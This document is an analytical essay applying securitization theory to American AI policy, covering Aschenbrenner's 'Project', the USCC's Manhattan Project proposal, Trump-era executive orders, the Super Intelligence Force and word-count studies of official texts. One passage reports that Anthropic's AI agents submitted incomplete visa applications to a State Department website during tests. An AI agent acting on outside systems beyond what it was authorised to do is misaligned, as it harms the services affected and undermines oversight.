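# Securitization of AI: national security framing and ordinary deliberation about safety

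## Securitization theory and how to test it

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival and therefore accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The idea comes from security studies, the branch of international relations that studies war, defence and other dangers to states. In *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson trace it to a working paper that Ole Wæver wrote in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. Wæver, who worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, set out the full theory in 1998 with two colleagues, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. Other scholars came to call the three of them the Copenhagen School.

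Researchers have mostly used the theory to study migration, religion, the environment and epidemics, and artificial intelligence is a newer case. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some American officials have also presented AI as a contest on which the nation's survival depends. If the theory is right, such talk can take decisions about AI safety away from ordinary deliberation, meaning published rules, open argument, legislative votes, court review and the scrutiny of independent experts. The theory needs to be more precise before anyone can test whether this has happened.

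### Security as a speech act

In the 1980s, many scholars wanted to widen the meaning of security. They argued that military attack is only one of the things that can ruin a life, so security should also cover poverty, human rights and pollution. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that they had kept the two assumptions that most needed challenging: that security is a fact that exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better.

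Wæver drew on J. L. Austin's philosophy of language to argue against treating security as a prior fact. Austin had pointed out that people use some sentences to act rather than to describe. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, or who names a ship, changes a state of affairs by speaking. Philosophers call such an utterance a speech act, and Wæver argued that "security" works in the same way. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, the speaker claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver therefore held that something is by definition a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so".

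Wæver argued that the word "security" gives an issue priority over others. He defined a security problem as one that could end the state's existence as a sovereign unit. Survival comes before questions such as tax policy because a state has to exist to deal with them. He took the rest of the argument from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. A government goes to war for political reasons, but once at war it has to fight to win, since holding back would mean losing the political aim too. Wæver thought that a non-military issue could acquire the same structure, with a challenge, a test of will, escalation, and an outcome that is either victory or defeat.

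Calling an issue a matter of security is also risky for the speaker. Wæver compares it to raising the bet in a card game, because the speaker turns one concrete dispute into a test of the whole order, and a failure damages far more than the original policy. Small states often avoid the word "security" for this reason. Wæver gives the example of Finland, which during the Cold War took care not to call Soviet pressure an infringement of its sovereignty because it could have done nothing about the pressure.

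### From the attempt to its acceptance

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) turned this into a method for distinguishing securitization from ordinary political agenda-setting. The process begins with a securitizing actor, the person or body that makes the claim. This is usually a president or minister, but it can also be a bureaucracy, lobbyist or pressure group. The actor names a referent object, which is whatever the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive. The referent object is most often the state, but it may also be a whole economy, a religious community or, in environmental politics, a single species. Naming it lets a listener ask, as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests, about security for whom, from what and by whom.

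The actor then claims that some development threatens the referent object's existence and demands exceptional measures. These set aside rules that would otherwise bind, such as requirements to publish, hold a legislative vote, or submit to court review. The claim and the demand together make up a securitizing move.

A securitizing move is an attempt that succeeds when its audience, the people whose acceptance the measures need, agrees both that the threat is real and that the remedy fits. Depending on the measure, the audience may be a parliament, a circle of officials, a group of companies or the public at large. Stritzel (2007) reports that the Copenhagen School itself defines securitization as a "successful speech act", so an alarming speech is not enough, though much loose writing on the subject treats every such speech as a securitization. Conditions such as the speaker's standing or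 a history of similar dangers can help a move succeed, but none guarantees it.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes these changes as movement along a scale. A non-politicized issue is one that governments and the public leave alone. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so officials make decisions about it, spend money on it, and face open disagreement under the usual procedures. A securitized issue is handled outside those procedures. Issues can move in either direction, and their position doesn't necessarily reflect how much harm they do. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments still treat road safety as a matter for ordinary regulation, while since September 2001 they have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

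### A worked example: Covid-19 in France

Baele and Thomson treat the Covid-19 pandemic as close to a textbook case of securitization, and France shows the whole process. In 2019 hardly anyone outside virology thought about coronaviruses. In the first weeks of 2020 the new virus became a topic of health policy, with the usual arguments about hospital capacity and travel. On 16 March President Emmanuel Macron, the securitizing actor, told the country it was "at war". His referent objects were his fellow citizens and the cohesion of the nation. He admitted that his decisions had no precedent in peacetime and said security required them.

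The next day France went into lockdown. Within a week Parliament passed a law creating a state of health emergency, which let the government confine people to their homes and close businesses by decree. Parliament was an audience with the power to refuse, and it accepted. The rules set aside included important ones, such as the freedom to move and to assemble. Desecuritization followed when the emergency regime lapsed in the summer of 2022 and Covid was again left to doctors, budgets and ordinary health law.

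Even this clear case fits the theory imperfectly. The lockdown began before the vote, so part of the acceptance came after the measures were already in force. During the emergency, opponents in many countries demanded more parliamentary scrutiny and more proportionate rules. Sweden faced the same virus but largely avoided the language of war and relied on individual responsibility and softer norms.

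### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver thought the return to ordinary politics was usually the better outcome, drawing on the example of Cold War Europe. The communist governments of the East treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat to the system's survival, which gave them a standing excuse for repression. Wæver likens reform under such conditions to a game in which the opponent can change the rules at any time. Western supporters of détente, the policy of easing East-West tension, tried to remove this excuse by accepting the existing borders and regimes. They hoped Eastern leaders would then handle trade, travel and human rights as ordinary political issues. Wæver's slogan for this approach was "less security, more politics".

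He reads 1989 as a securitizing move that failed from within. Earlier crises had ended when a new leader called for order and the elite rallied. In 1989 the elites had lost confidence in their own story, and nobody wanted to call for order. He thinks détente made the collapse possible by softening the regimes, but did not cause it.

Wæver's second case was the environment. He advised against calling it a security issue, although the temptation is strongest here because the danger may be grave and the label gets attention. Security thinking assumes that someone intends harm, which isn't true of pollution. It also hands the problem to centralized state bodies, which Richard Moss, cited by Wæver, considered badly suited to most environmental problems. And it directs suspicion at foreigners and away from a country's own emissions. Buzan had suggested making producers, consumers and tax officials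 count environmental costs, which is probably more useful than giving a ministry emergency powers.

Wæver does not regard security and insecurity as opposites, because both involve a threat. A country feels secure when it has an answer to the threat and insecure when it has none, but either way it organizes its thinking around the threat. He hoped for a condition in which people no longer organize the discussion around the threat at all, which a country cannot reach by adding more security.

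He does grant, at the end of the 1995 chapter, that securitization may at times seem necessary. He suggests that someone worried about renewed rivalry between European powers might reasonably present Europe's fragmentation as a security threat. Research on epidemics has also found mixed effects. Baele and Thomson summarize Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which found that the security label raised the disease on the political agenda and released money, but also favoured national responses over international cooperation and shifted work from civil society to military and intelligence organizations able to override patients' civil liberties.

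### Later revisions

Much later work criticizes the Copenhagen account as too mechanical because it implies that a leader need only speak to securitize an issue. Thierry Balzacq proposed in 2005 that securitization is an interaction, in which the audience brings its own experience and the parties have unequal power. In *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) distinguish two views of context that follow from this dispute. On the internalist view, which they attribute to the Copenhagen School, saying "security" changes the situation in which the speaker says it. On the externalist view, the situation itself affects which speakers have authority and what their words mean to the audience. For example, a warning about a foreign rival will sound different in the week after an attack than in a quiet decade. Vuori has defended the speech-act reading against these critics,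 arguing that it can take context seriously and still hold people responsible for using the language of security.

Another group, known as the Paris School, moved attention away from speeches altogether. Didier Bigo studied what he calls professionals of insecurity, such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. They share methods and interests, and they draw authority from the belief that they know more about threats than outsiders do. Because the same network of agencies deals with terrorism, drug trafficking, migration and asylum, these subjects come to look like parts of a single "security continuum", and people lose sight of other ways of seeing them, for instance as questions of social inequality. This can happen without a president declaring an emergency. Balzacq found something similar in the European Union, where shared databases helped turn some of the officials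 who used them into security professionals.

This is important for explaining a secret procedure inside a government agency. The procedure may result from a claim about national survival, or it may be how the agency handles every subject.

Writing about climate policy in 2012, Olaf Corry added a category that the Copenhagen scale lacks. Riskification means treating an issue as a risk that society must manage continuously, through precaution and regulation, rather than as an enemy to defeat. It differs from securitization partly in that policymakers try to change the conditions that make harm possible, often by making their own society less vulnerable, instead of trying to find and stop the agent that would do the harm. Building codes and bank stress tests are examples, since both assume that serious harm is possible but work within normal constitutional rules. An official who calls a technology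 dangerous may therefore be riskifying it rather than securitizing it. Researchers have since applied this distinction to government documents on AI. Some migration scholars have reached a similar view of European border policy, which Andrew Neal thought was better described as "risk management" than as securitization.

### Objections and replies

Critics most often attack the theory's account of the audience. Securitization depends on the audience accepting a security claim, but the theory barely specifies who the audience is or how to recognize its acceptance. According to Balzacq and colleagues, the 1998 book requires only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make it possible to justify emergency measures, which is hard to observe. Wæver has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition. In later work with Buzan on macrosecuritization (securitization above the level of the state),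 he found the relevant audiences almost impossible to identify. One proposed remedy is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but this is nearly circular, since acceptance was meant to explain the policy.

A better reply is to divide the audience. Léonard and Kaunert draw on public policy research to distinguish several audiences and trace how they affect one another. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal support, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as his example. Tony Blair never won over public opinion, but he won the vote in Parliament and Britain went to war. The audience that matters most, then, is the one that can grant or withhold the authority to act, though the lack of public consent is still worth recording.

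The term "exceptional" is also hard to apply. Tugba Basaran examined the waiting zones where states hold travellers inside airports with few of the normal protections, and found that ordinary legislation had created them. France's health emergency likewise rested on an Act of Parliament. If legislatures can create emergencies through the usual process, normal and exceptional politics become harder to tell apart, and in countries without much rule of law the distinction may hardly exist. Balzacq and colleagues conclude that exceptional measures cannot be the standard for judging whether securitization has occurred.

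That conclusion gives up too much. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes a narrower phrase from the 1998 book, which describes emergency measures as "beyond rules that would otherwise bind". An investigator can test for such measures by naming a rule, showing that it applied, and showing that somebody suspended or bypassed it. This test will miss the slow accumulation of routine that interests the Paris School, so finding no such case does not show that nothing changed.

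The remaining objection, and the most fundamental, is that securitization theory studies how people come to see something as a threat but does not judge whether they are right. Many defence scholars find this frivolous. The theory's defenders answer that it has always been compatible with the existence of real dangers; Wæver says explicitly that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintended. He asked what follows from handling a danger in one way rather than another, which can be asked of real and imaginary dangers alike. Rita Floyd went further and drew up criteria for a "just securitization", conditions that together would make resorting to emergency measures morally right.

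The defence is sound but incomplete, because a real danger can lead to exceptional measures by itself. If a dam is about to burst, the police will clear the valley however the mayor describes the threat. An analyst who does not assess the dam's condition cannot tell how much the mayor's words contributed to the evacuation.

### Four questions

Applied to AI, these arguments reduce to four questions, to put to each speech, order or secret rule in turn.

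1. Was survival invoked? The speaker has to claim that a nation, humanity or some other referent object may not survive, and has to ask for exceptional measures on that ground. Talk of competitiveness, leadership or risk does not suffice, however urgent the tone.
2. Did the relevant audience accept? The answer depends on who could have refused. A vote, an appropriation or a company's agreement to comply counts as evidence of formal acceptance; opinion polls bear on moral support. Silence is weak evidence of either.
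3. Was a rule that would otherwise bind set aside? A new programme or a larger budget is ordinary politics, even under a martial name.
4. Did the framing cause this, or would commercial interest, ideology or a real danger have produced it anyway?

The last question is by far the hardest, and the existing literature offers limited help with it. Balzacq and colleagues note that scholars have mostly studied successful securitizations, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes them from failed ones. Baele and Thomson cite earlier work in which Baele and a colleague called method the field's "Achilles' heel."

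Timing and comparisons between countries can help show whether security language led to a measure. If officials drafted the measure before anyone spoke of survival, that language cannot have been its source, though it may have helped the measure pass. Sweden's milder pandemic rules suggest that the virus alone did not dictate the French lockdown, but the two countries also have different constitutions and health agencies, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of calling the pandemic a "war". Motives are even harder to establish, because a company that would profit from secrecy and an official who sincerely fears an enemy may ask for the same exemption in the same words. Researchers can sometimes tell them apart by looking at whether they still ask for the exemption when the security argument is unavailable, and what reason they give instead.

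## How American officials and advisers made AI a matter of national survival

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave Washington much of its vocabulary for AI. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its March 2021 final report, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete or defend itself in an age of AI. It proposed ordinary remedies, such as more money, more training and new coordinating offices. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, still draws on that report. The think tank's *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) repeats a proposal that a government could carry out without setting aside any rule. It calls for an office that would regularly compare American technology with that of rivals, so that policymakers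 can set priorities.

In 2024 two documents asked for much more.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the future of AI, in June 2024. He had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027 and superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) by 2030.

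Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. He thinks the leading country might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

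Aschenbrenner then argues that China could win. American companies were ahead in 2024, but Chinese factories could already make chips with features as small as those in Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. It still needed the algorithms, and he expected it to steal them. In *Lock Down the Labs* he complains that AI companies barely vet their staff, that researchers gossip at parties, and that a spy could look through the office windows. He thought key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months and that the damage would be irreversible.

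He therefore wants AI researchers to work in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material, with security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like secure military bases. The National Security Agency would keep trying to break in, to find weaknesses before China did. He thinks this requires the government, since only a government can threaten leakers with prison. In *IV. The Project* he predicts that the leading companies will more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort by 2027 or 2028. He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

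This is a full securitizing move. Aschenbrenner is the securitizing actor, and his referent objects are the United States and the "free world", whose "very survival" he believes is at stake. The threat is a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence. He asks for secrecy and personal restrictions far beyond anything AI companies then imposed. He also rejects ordinary procedure, much as Wæver's borrowing from Clausewitz would suggest. Regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, he writes, but a fast transition will be "more like fighting a war". He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" and would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. Until then, he argues, a long American lead would provide the time for safety work.

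Aschenbrenner would probably object to this reading, since he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the state will step in whether or not anyone wants it to. He compares the coming change to Covid-19, which most Americans ignored until, within weeks, the country shut down and Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP. But he also calls the Project the "only sane" option and urges readers to start treating AGI as an existential challenge to national security. Predicting that something is inevitable can also work as a demand, because it leaves people only the timing to decide, and he recommends starting early.

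Aschenbrenner does want to keep some of the usual checks. Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and he thinks the country should avoid repeating that and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Accountability is also part of his case for the Project. He does not want a company's chief executive to have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he trusts courts and constitutional limits more than a company's board. This is a serious argument that critics of the Project still need to answer. But he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how checks and balances would operate inside such a programme, and the secrecy he asks for would make them harder to apply.

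Aschenbrenner's evidence about China is weaker. He writes that he does not know the Communist Party's intentions, and he infers the danger from its record, which includes the mass deaths under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. That record is a good reason to fear what the party might do with superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the party was trying to build it. He thought China's leaders had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean, so the race he described was partly a prediction about how they would behave once they did.

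Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the essay's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. He also mentioned Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which gives Aschenbrenner a commercial interest in the subject. Futerman, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, used securitization theory to argue that the essay puts national security dangerously far ahead of other concerns. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay's predictions with events up to May 2026 and judged that most of the political ones had failed or gone into reverse. It is a little early to judge Aschenbrenner's prediction about the Project, which he expected to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

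### The commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official body that advises Congress, made a similar request. The first recommendation in its annual report of November 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The executive branch would receive money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission also wanted AI supplies to have a high priority rating under defence procurement rules.

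*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a programme of this kind, reports that people in Silicon Valley had for years discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, so the commissioners may not have got the idea from Aschenbrenner. The study does group the commission's text with Aschenbrenner's among "growing calls" for government involvement. Its language is closer to Aschenbrenner's than to the commission's. It says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab and that the stakes are too high to leave things as they are.

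The USCC explained its reasoning in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. It argued that the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power and benefit economically far into the century, especially where the first country to develop them keeps an advantage. It added that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had recognized the benefits of seizing the "high ground" of innovation. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the recommendation on similar grounds, telling Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

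All of this concerns technology in general. China may well want to lead in technology without having a crash programme for AGI, and the recommendation makes most sense if China has one. The commission's comparison of the two countries is also about technology in general. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as calling the countries "neck and neck", but with the leader varying from one technology to another. The headline also shows how a claim can gain authority as it is repeated, since it credits Congress with a proposal that came from its advisers.

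On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the commission's evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In the title, he also accused the people warning of a race of helping to create it. If China's leaders had not decided to pursue AGI at all costs, a militarized American programme would give them a strong reason to do so.

The commission has since published work that complicates the idea of a race to a single goal. *Two Loops*, a USCC working paper from March 2026, describes a Chinese strategy of releasing models openly and using them throughout manufacturing. Factories that use the models produce data that improves later systems. The paper concludes that China could gain an advantage this way even if American controls kept it from getting the most advanced chips. This doesn't rule out a Chinese push for AGI as well, but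 it suggests that an American programme to reach AGI first might not address much of the competition.

The 2024 recommendations contain nothing about the safety, evaluation or alignment of AI (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend). The commission did ask Congress's auditors to investigate the reliability of safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices imported from China, but it did not ask for any comparable check on the American AI systems whose development it wanted to speed up.

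Whether the recommendation was a full securitizing move depends on how much weight one gives to the words "Manhattan Project". The stated danger is losing power and wealth to China, which falls short of a threat to the nation's survival, and a new programme approved and funded by Congress is ordinary politics. The comparison suggests more, because the original project was a secret wartime effort to build a bomb before an enemy did. But the commissioners did not keep to that comparison. Commissioner Michael Kuiken talked to Axios (2025) about the advantages of moving first and compared the effort with the space race and the Apollo programme, which was also expensive and competitive but which NASA ran in public view. The recommendation is best described as an incomplete securitizing move, because its claim about survival comes only from a historical analogy.

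### From survival to dominance

Days after returning to the presidency in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it national policy to sustain and enhance American "dominance" in AI in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. That aim is different from treating AI as a matter of national survival.

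The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, took a similar line, but it mainly called on regulators to interfere less. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later described it as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations that hold American AI back. The day the plan was released, Trump also signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order meant to get other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and rules. Aschenbrenner had wanted the country to guard AI secrets as closely as the blueprints of a nuclear submarine. Promoting AI exports seems at odds with that, although a company can sell chips and services abroad while keeping its best models secret.

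The Manhattan Project comparison appeared again in November 2025, when Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) described a "race for global technology dominance" and likened the new effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The programme is much milder than that comparison suggests, since it aims to speed up scientific discovery and does not set out to acquire AGI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary is to bring together the national laboratories, their supercomputers and the government's scientific data. The Department of Energy will build a platform on which AI systems help to plan and run experiments.

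Genesis is therefore a useful control case for the USCC recommendation. Both invoke the Manhattan Project, but Trump did so to launch a research project that a government could have announced in any decade. The Department of Energy's laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, so the reference may reflect institutional pride as much as fear. Counting every mention of the Manhattan Project as a securitizing move would misclassify Genesis.

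By June 2026 the administration had begun to describe AI itself as a source of danger. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump wrote that advanced capabilities strengthen the country but also raise "new national security considerations" that agencies need to handle together. In the same passage he said he would not stifle the industry with burdensome regulation. The mild word "considerations" fits riskification better than it fits an emergency.

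### "Super Intelligence" and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". He told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows, according to STL.News's *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not the wording of statutes. The stated reason, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, is that the most advanced systems have outgrown what people used to mean by artificial intelligence. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the new term.

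The renaming is not a securitizing move, because it involves no threat or enemy and requires only different words. It does make the language harder to follow. For Aschenbrenner, superintelligence was a future technology that could decide wars. American officials now use almost the same word for AI in general, including systems that help people write software. This could make ordinary products sound like strategic weapons, or it could make the word less alarming. There is no good evidence yet on which is happening.

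Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), he had promised a body modelled on the Space Force, the military branch he set up in his first term. The new force is a committee of officials that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior technology official from the Pentagon and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump gave it the job of keeping the United States in the lead while protecting Americans' interests.

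Putting an intelligence chief in charge matters even without any talk of survival. Bigo's work on security professionals suggests that such officials bring their own habits to a subject, including a preference for secrecy. But Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has been an intelligence official only since August. Two of his three colleagues come from consumer protection and personnel management. The appointment makes a security approach to AI more likely, but it doesn't show that officials have adopted one.

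In September, Clayton called superintelligence a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," but he didn't say that the nation would perish if it came second. The bluntest talk of survival that autumn came from AI researchers who feared for humanity, and Trump largely dismissed it.

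The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this began the 120 days the Force has to settle how the government should handle AI, so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models. They did not discuss new laws or rules. They warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents or inadequate repairs. The Pentagon official is to build a system for reporting hacks, breaches and similar failures.

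The incident that drew the most attention involved an American company, Anthropic, rather than China. During tests between May and August, AI agents that Anthropic had developed submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton cited the case on 17 October while explaining why the Force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies were responsible for what their products did. A police officer on the beat enforces ordinary law, and mandatory reporting is the kind of precaution covered by Corry's concept of riskification.

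The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Its founding memorandum, dated 13 October and announced on 5 November, again counts foreign enemies among the dangers. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists these dangers as misuse of AI by foreign states, by international criminal organizations and by people or companies engaged in fraud and other crimes. The department will coordinate investigations, set priorities for prosecutors and advise on legislation. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, spoke of "bad actors at home or abroad" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors will still have to prove their cases in court, so these measures are not exceptional in the theory's sense.

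### Who spoke of survival

The table sets the main statements side by side. The last column covers the claim and the request, not their acceptance.

| Statement | Referent object | Threat | Urgency | Measure requested | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | The United States and the "free world" | China builds or steals superintelligence | Leaks within 12 to 24 months | Secrecy, vetting, a merged national project | Full securitizing move |
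| USCC recommendation, November 2024 | American power and prosperity | China reaches AGI first | A race, with no date | Funding, contracts, priority for supplies | Incomplete: survival only by analogy |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American leadership | Regulation and foreign rivals | A race | Deregulation | Competition |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | American leadership in technology | Falling behind | Compared with wartime | A shared research platform | Competition, in wartime language |
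| Renaming order, September 2026 | None | None | None | New official terms | Neither |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | American leadership and the public | Not being first; AI incidents | 120 days | A report and incident reporting | Competition and riskification |

Aschenbrenner, who made the strongest claim about survival, held no public office, and the commission could only advise. Trump could have turned such a claim into orders, but he mostly talked about winning. This fits poorly with a theory in which the typical securitizing actor is a leader with the standing to declare an emergency. Officials may not have believed the nation's existence was at stake. Or, like Finland in Wæver's example, they may have seen what the claim would commit them to. An administration that wants to free AI companies from regulation has a reason to avoid language that would justify taking control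 of them.

Competitive language can still limit the choices a government is willing to consider. Clayton used it to reject a pause, and Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese companies. Neither man had to suspend existing rules or use special powers to avoid making new ones. Someone looking for exceptional measures would therefore find none here, even if the fear of coming second had ended consideration of a slowdown.

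## What studies of official language find in the United States, Europe and China

A few prominent speeches and orders may not be typical of how a government talks about AI, so several researchers have studied official language more widely. Some counted words, and others traced an argument through a government's documents.

### Counting threats in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) gathered 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organizations, individual experts and news outlets for *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They chose government documents that dealt explicitly with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so their collection can show how documents about security differ but not how much official writing on AI is about security.

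The researchers labeled passages by topic, using 30 labels, some taken from securitization theory and others added after an initial reading. They counted the labels with the program Atlas.ti. "Security" was used most, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had 383 uses and "adversary" 255. From these counts and a closer reading, they separated texts that name an enemy and demand urgent action from texts that discuss the causes of harm and propose precautions. They call the second pattern "risk-based securitization", though it is much closer to what Corry called riskification. Two texts fitted neither pattern, including a 2024 speech by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, that treated AI as ordinary politics.

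The clearest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the report. They attribute the difference mainly to each body's job, since a national security commission will tend to look for rivals and military uses.

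A third document, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, makes the "militarization" figures harder to interpret. The label accounts for 43.7% of the report's codings, four times the commission's share. The service briefs members of Congress and does not campaign for policies, but its report was about AI and national security, so it spent many pages on military uses of AI. The label evidently reflects a document's subject as well as its attitude, so a neutral list of military projects could score higher than a document urging a military buildup.

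Atlas.ti can also count co-occurrences, the cases in which two labels fall on the same passage. "Regulation" co-occurs with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" co-occurs with "adversary" 18 times. American writers who discuss regulating AI apparently say little about enemies. But the count doesn't reflect what a passage asserts, so a warning against treating China as an adversary would add as much to the total as a demand to do so. It also doesn't show whether the writer wanted to set a rule aside, which a securitizing move requires. Long documents weigh more heavily in the totals too, and the collection includes both the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and government reports that run to many pages.

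Researchers who code texts often have two people label the same passages separately and then measure how far they agree. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no such test. A second coder would probably still find more about regulation in Biden's order than in the commission's report, because the gap is wide. Smaller figures, such as the 5.5% of codings in the commission's report that were for "adversary", depend more on one person's judgement.

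Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the commission's interim report of November 2019, but they probably coded its final report. The commission confirmed the interim report's publication date in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The *Interim Report* (2019) has only 96 pages, and the last 27 are references, so 696 mentions of China would mean an average of about ten per page of main text. The *Final Report* by Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) has 756 pages, so the same count would mean less than one per page.

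This possible mistake affects Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's suggestion that threat language was typical of Donald Trump's first term and risk language of Biden's presidency. The final report came out after Biden took office, although the commissioners had done most of their work under Trump. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves call the pattern inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on trustworthy AI in government also leaned towards risk language.

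### Word networks in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts that the European Union, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025. They name the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative as examples, but do not list the rest.

Their program moves a window 15 words wide through each text and records which terms appear in it together. It then works out whether two terms, x and y, share a window more often than chance would produce:

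$$NPMI(x,y) = \frac{\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that the two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means that they never appear apart. Guo and Zhang linked terms with high enough scores into a network for each jurisdiction. Very common terms such as "AI" and "safety" get low scores because they appear everywhere, so Guo and Zhang kept their links if the raw counts were high enough.

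Guo and Zhang then measured each term's position by degree centrality, the share of the other terms it is linked to, and by eigenvector centrality, which is higher for terms linked to well-connected terms. They used eigenvector centrality to find what they call the "execution core", the procedures or sectors through which a government acts.

| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
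| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest term to "safety" or *anquan* | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| Uses of that closest term | 83 | 1 | about 9 |

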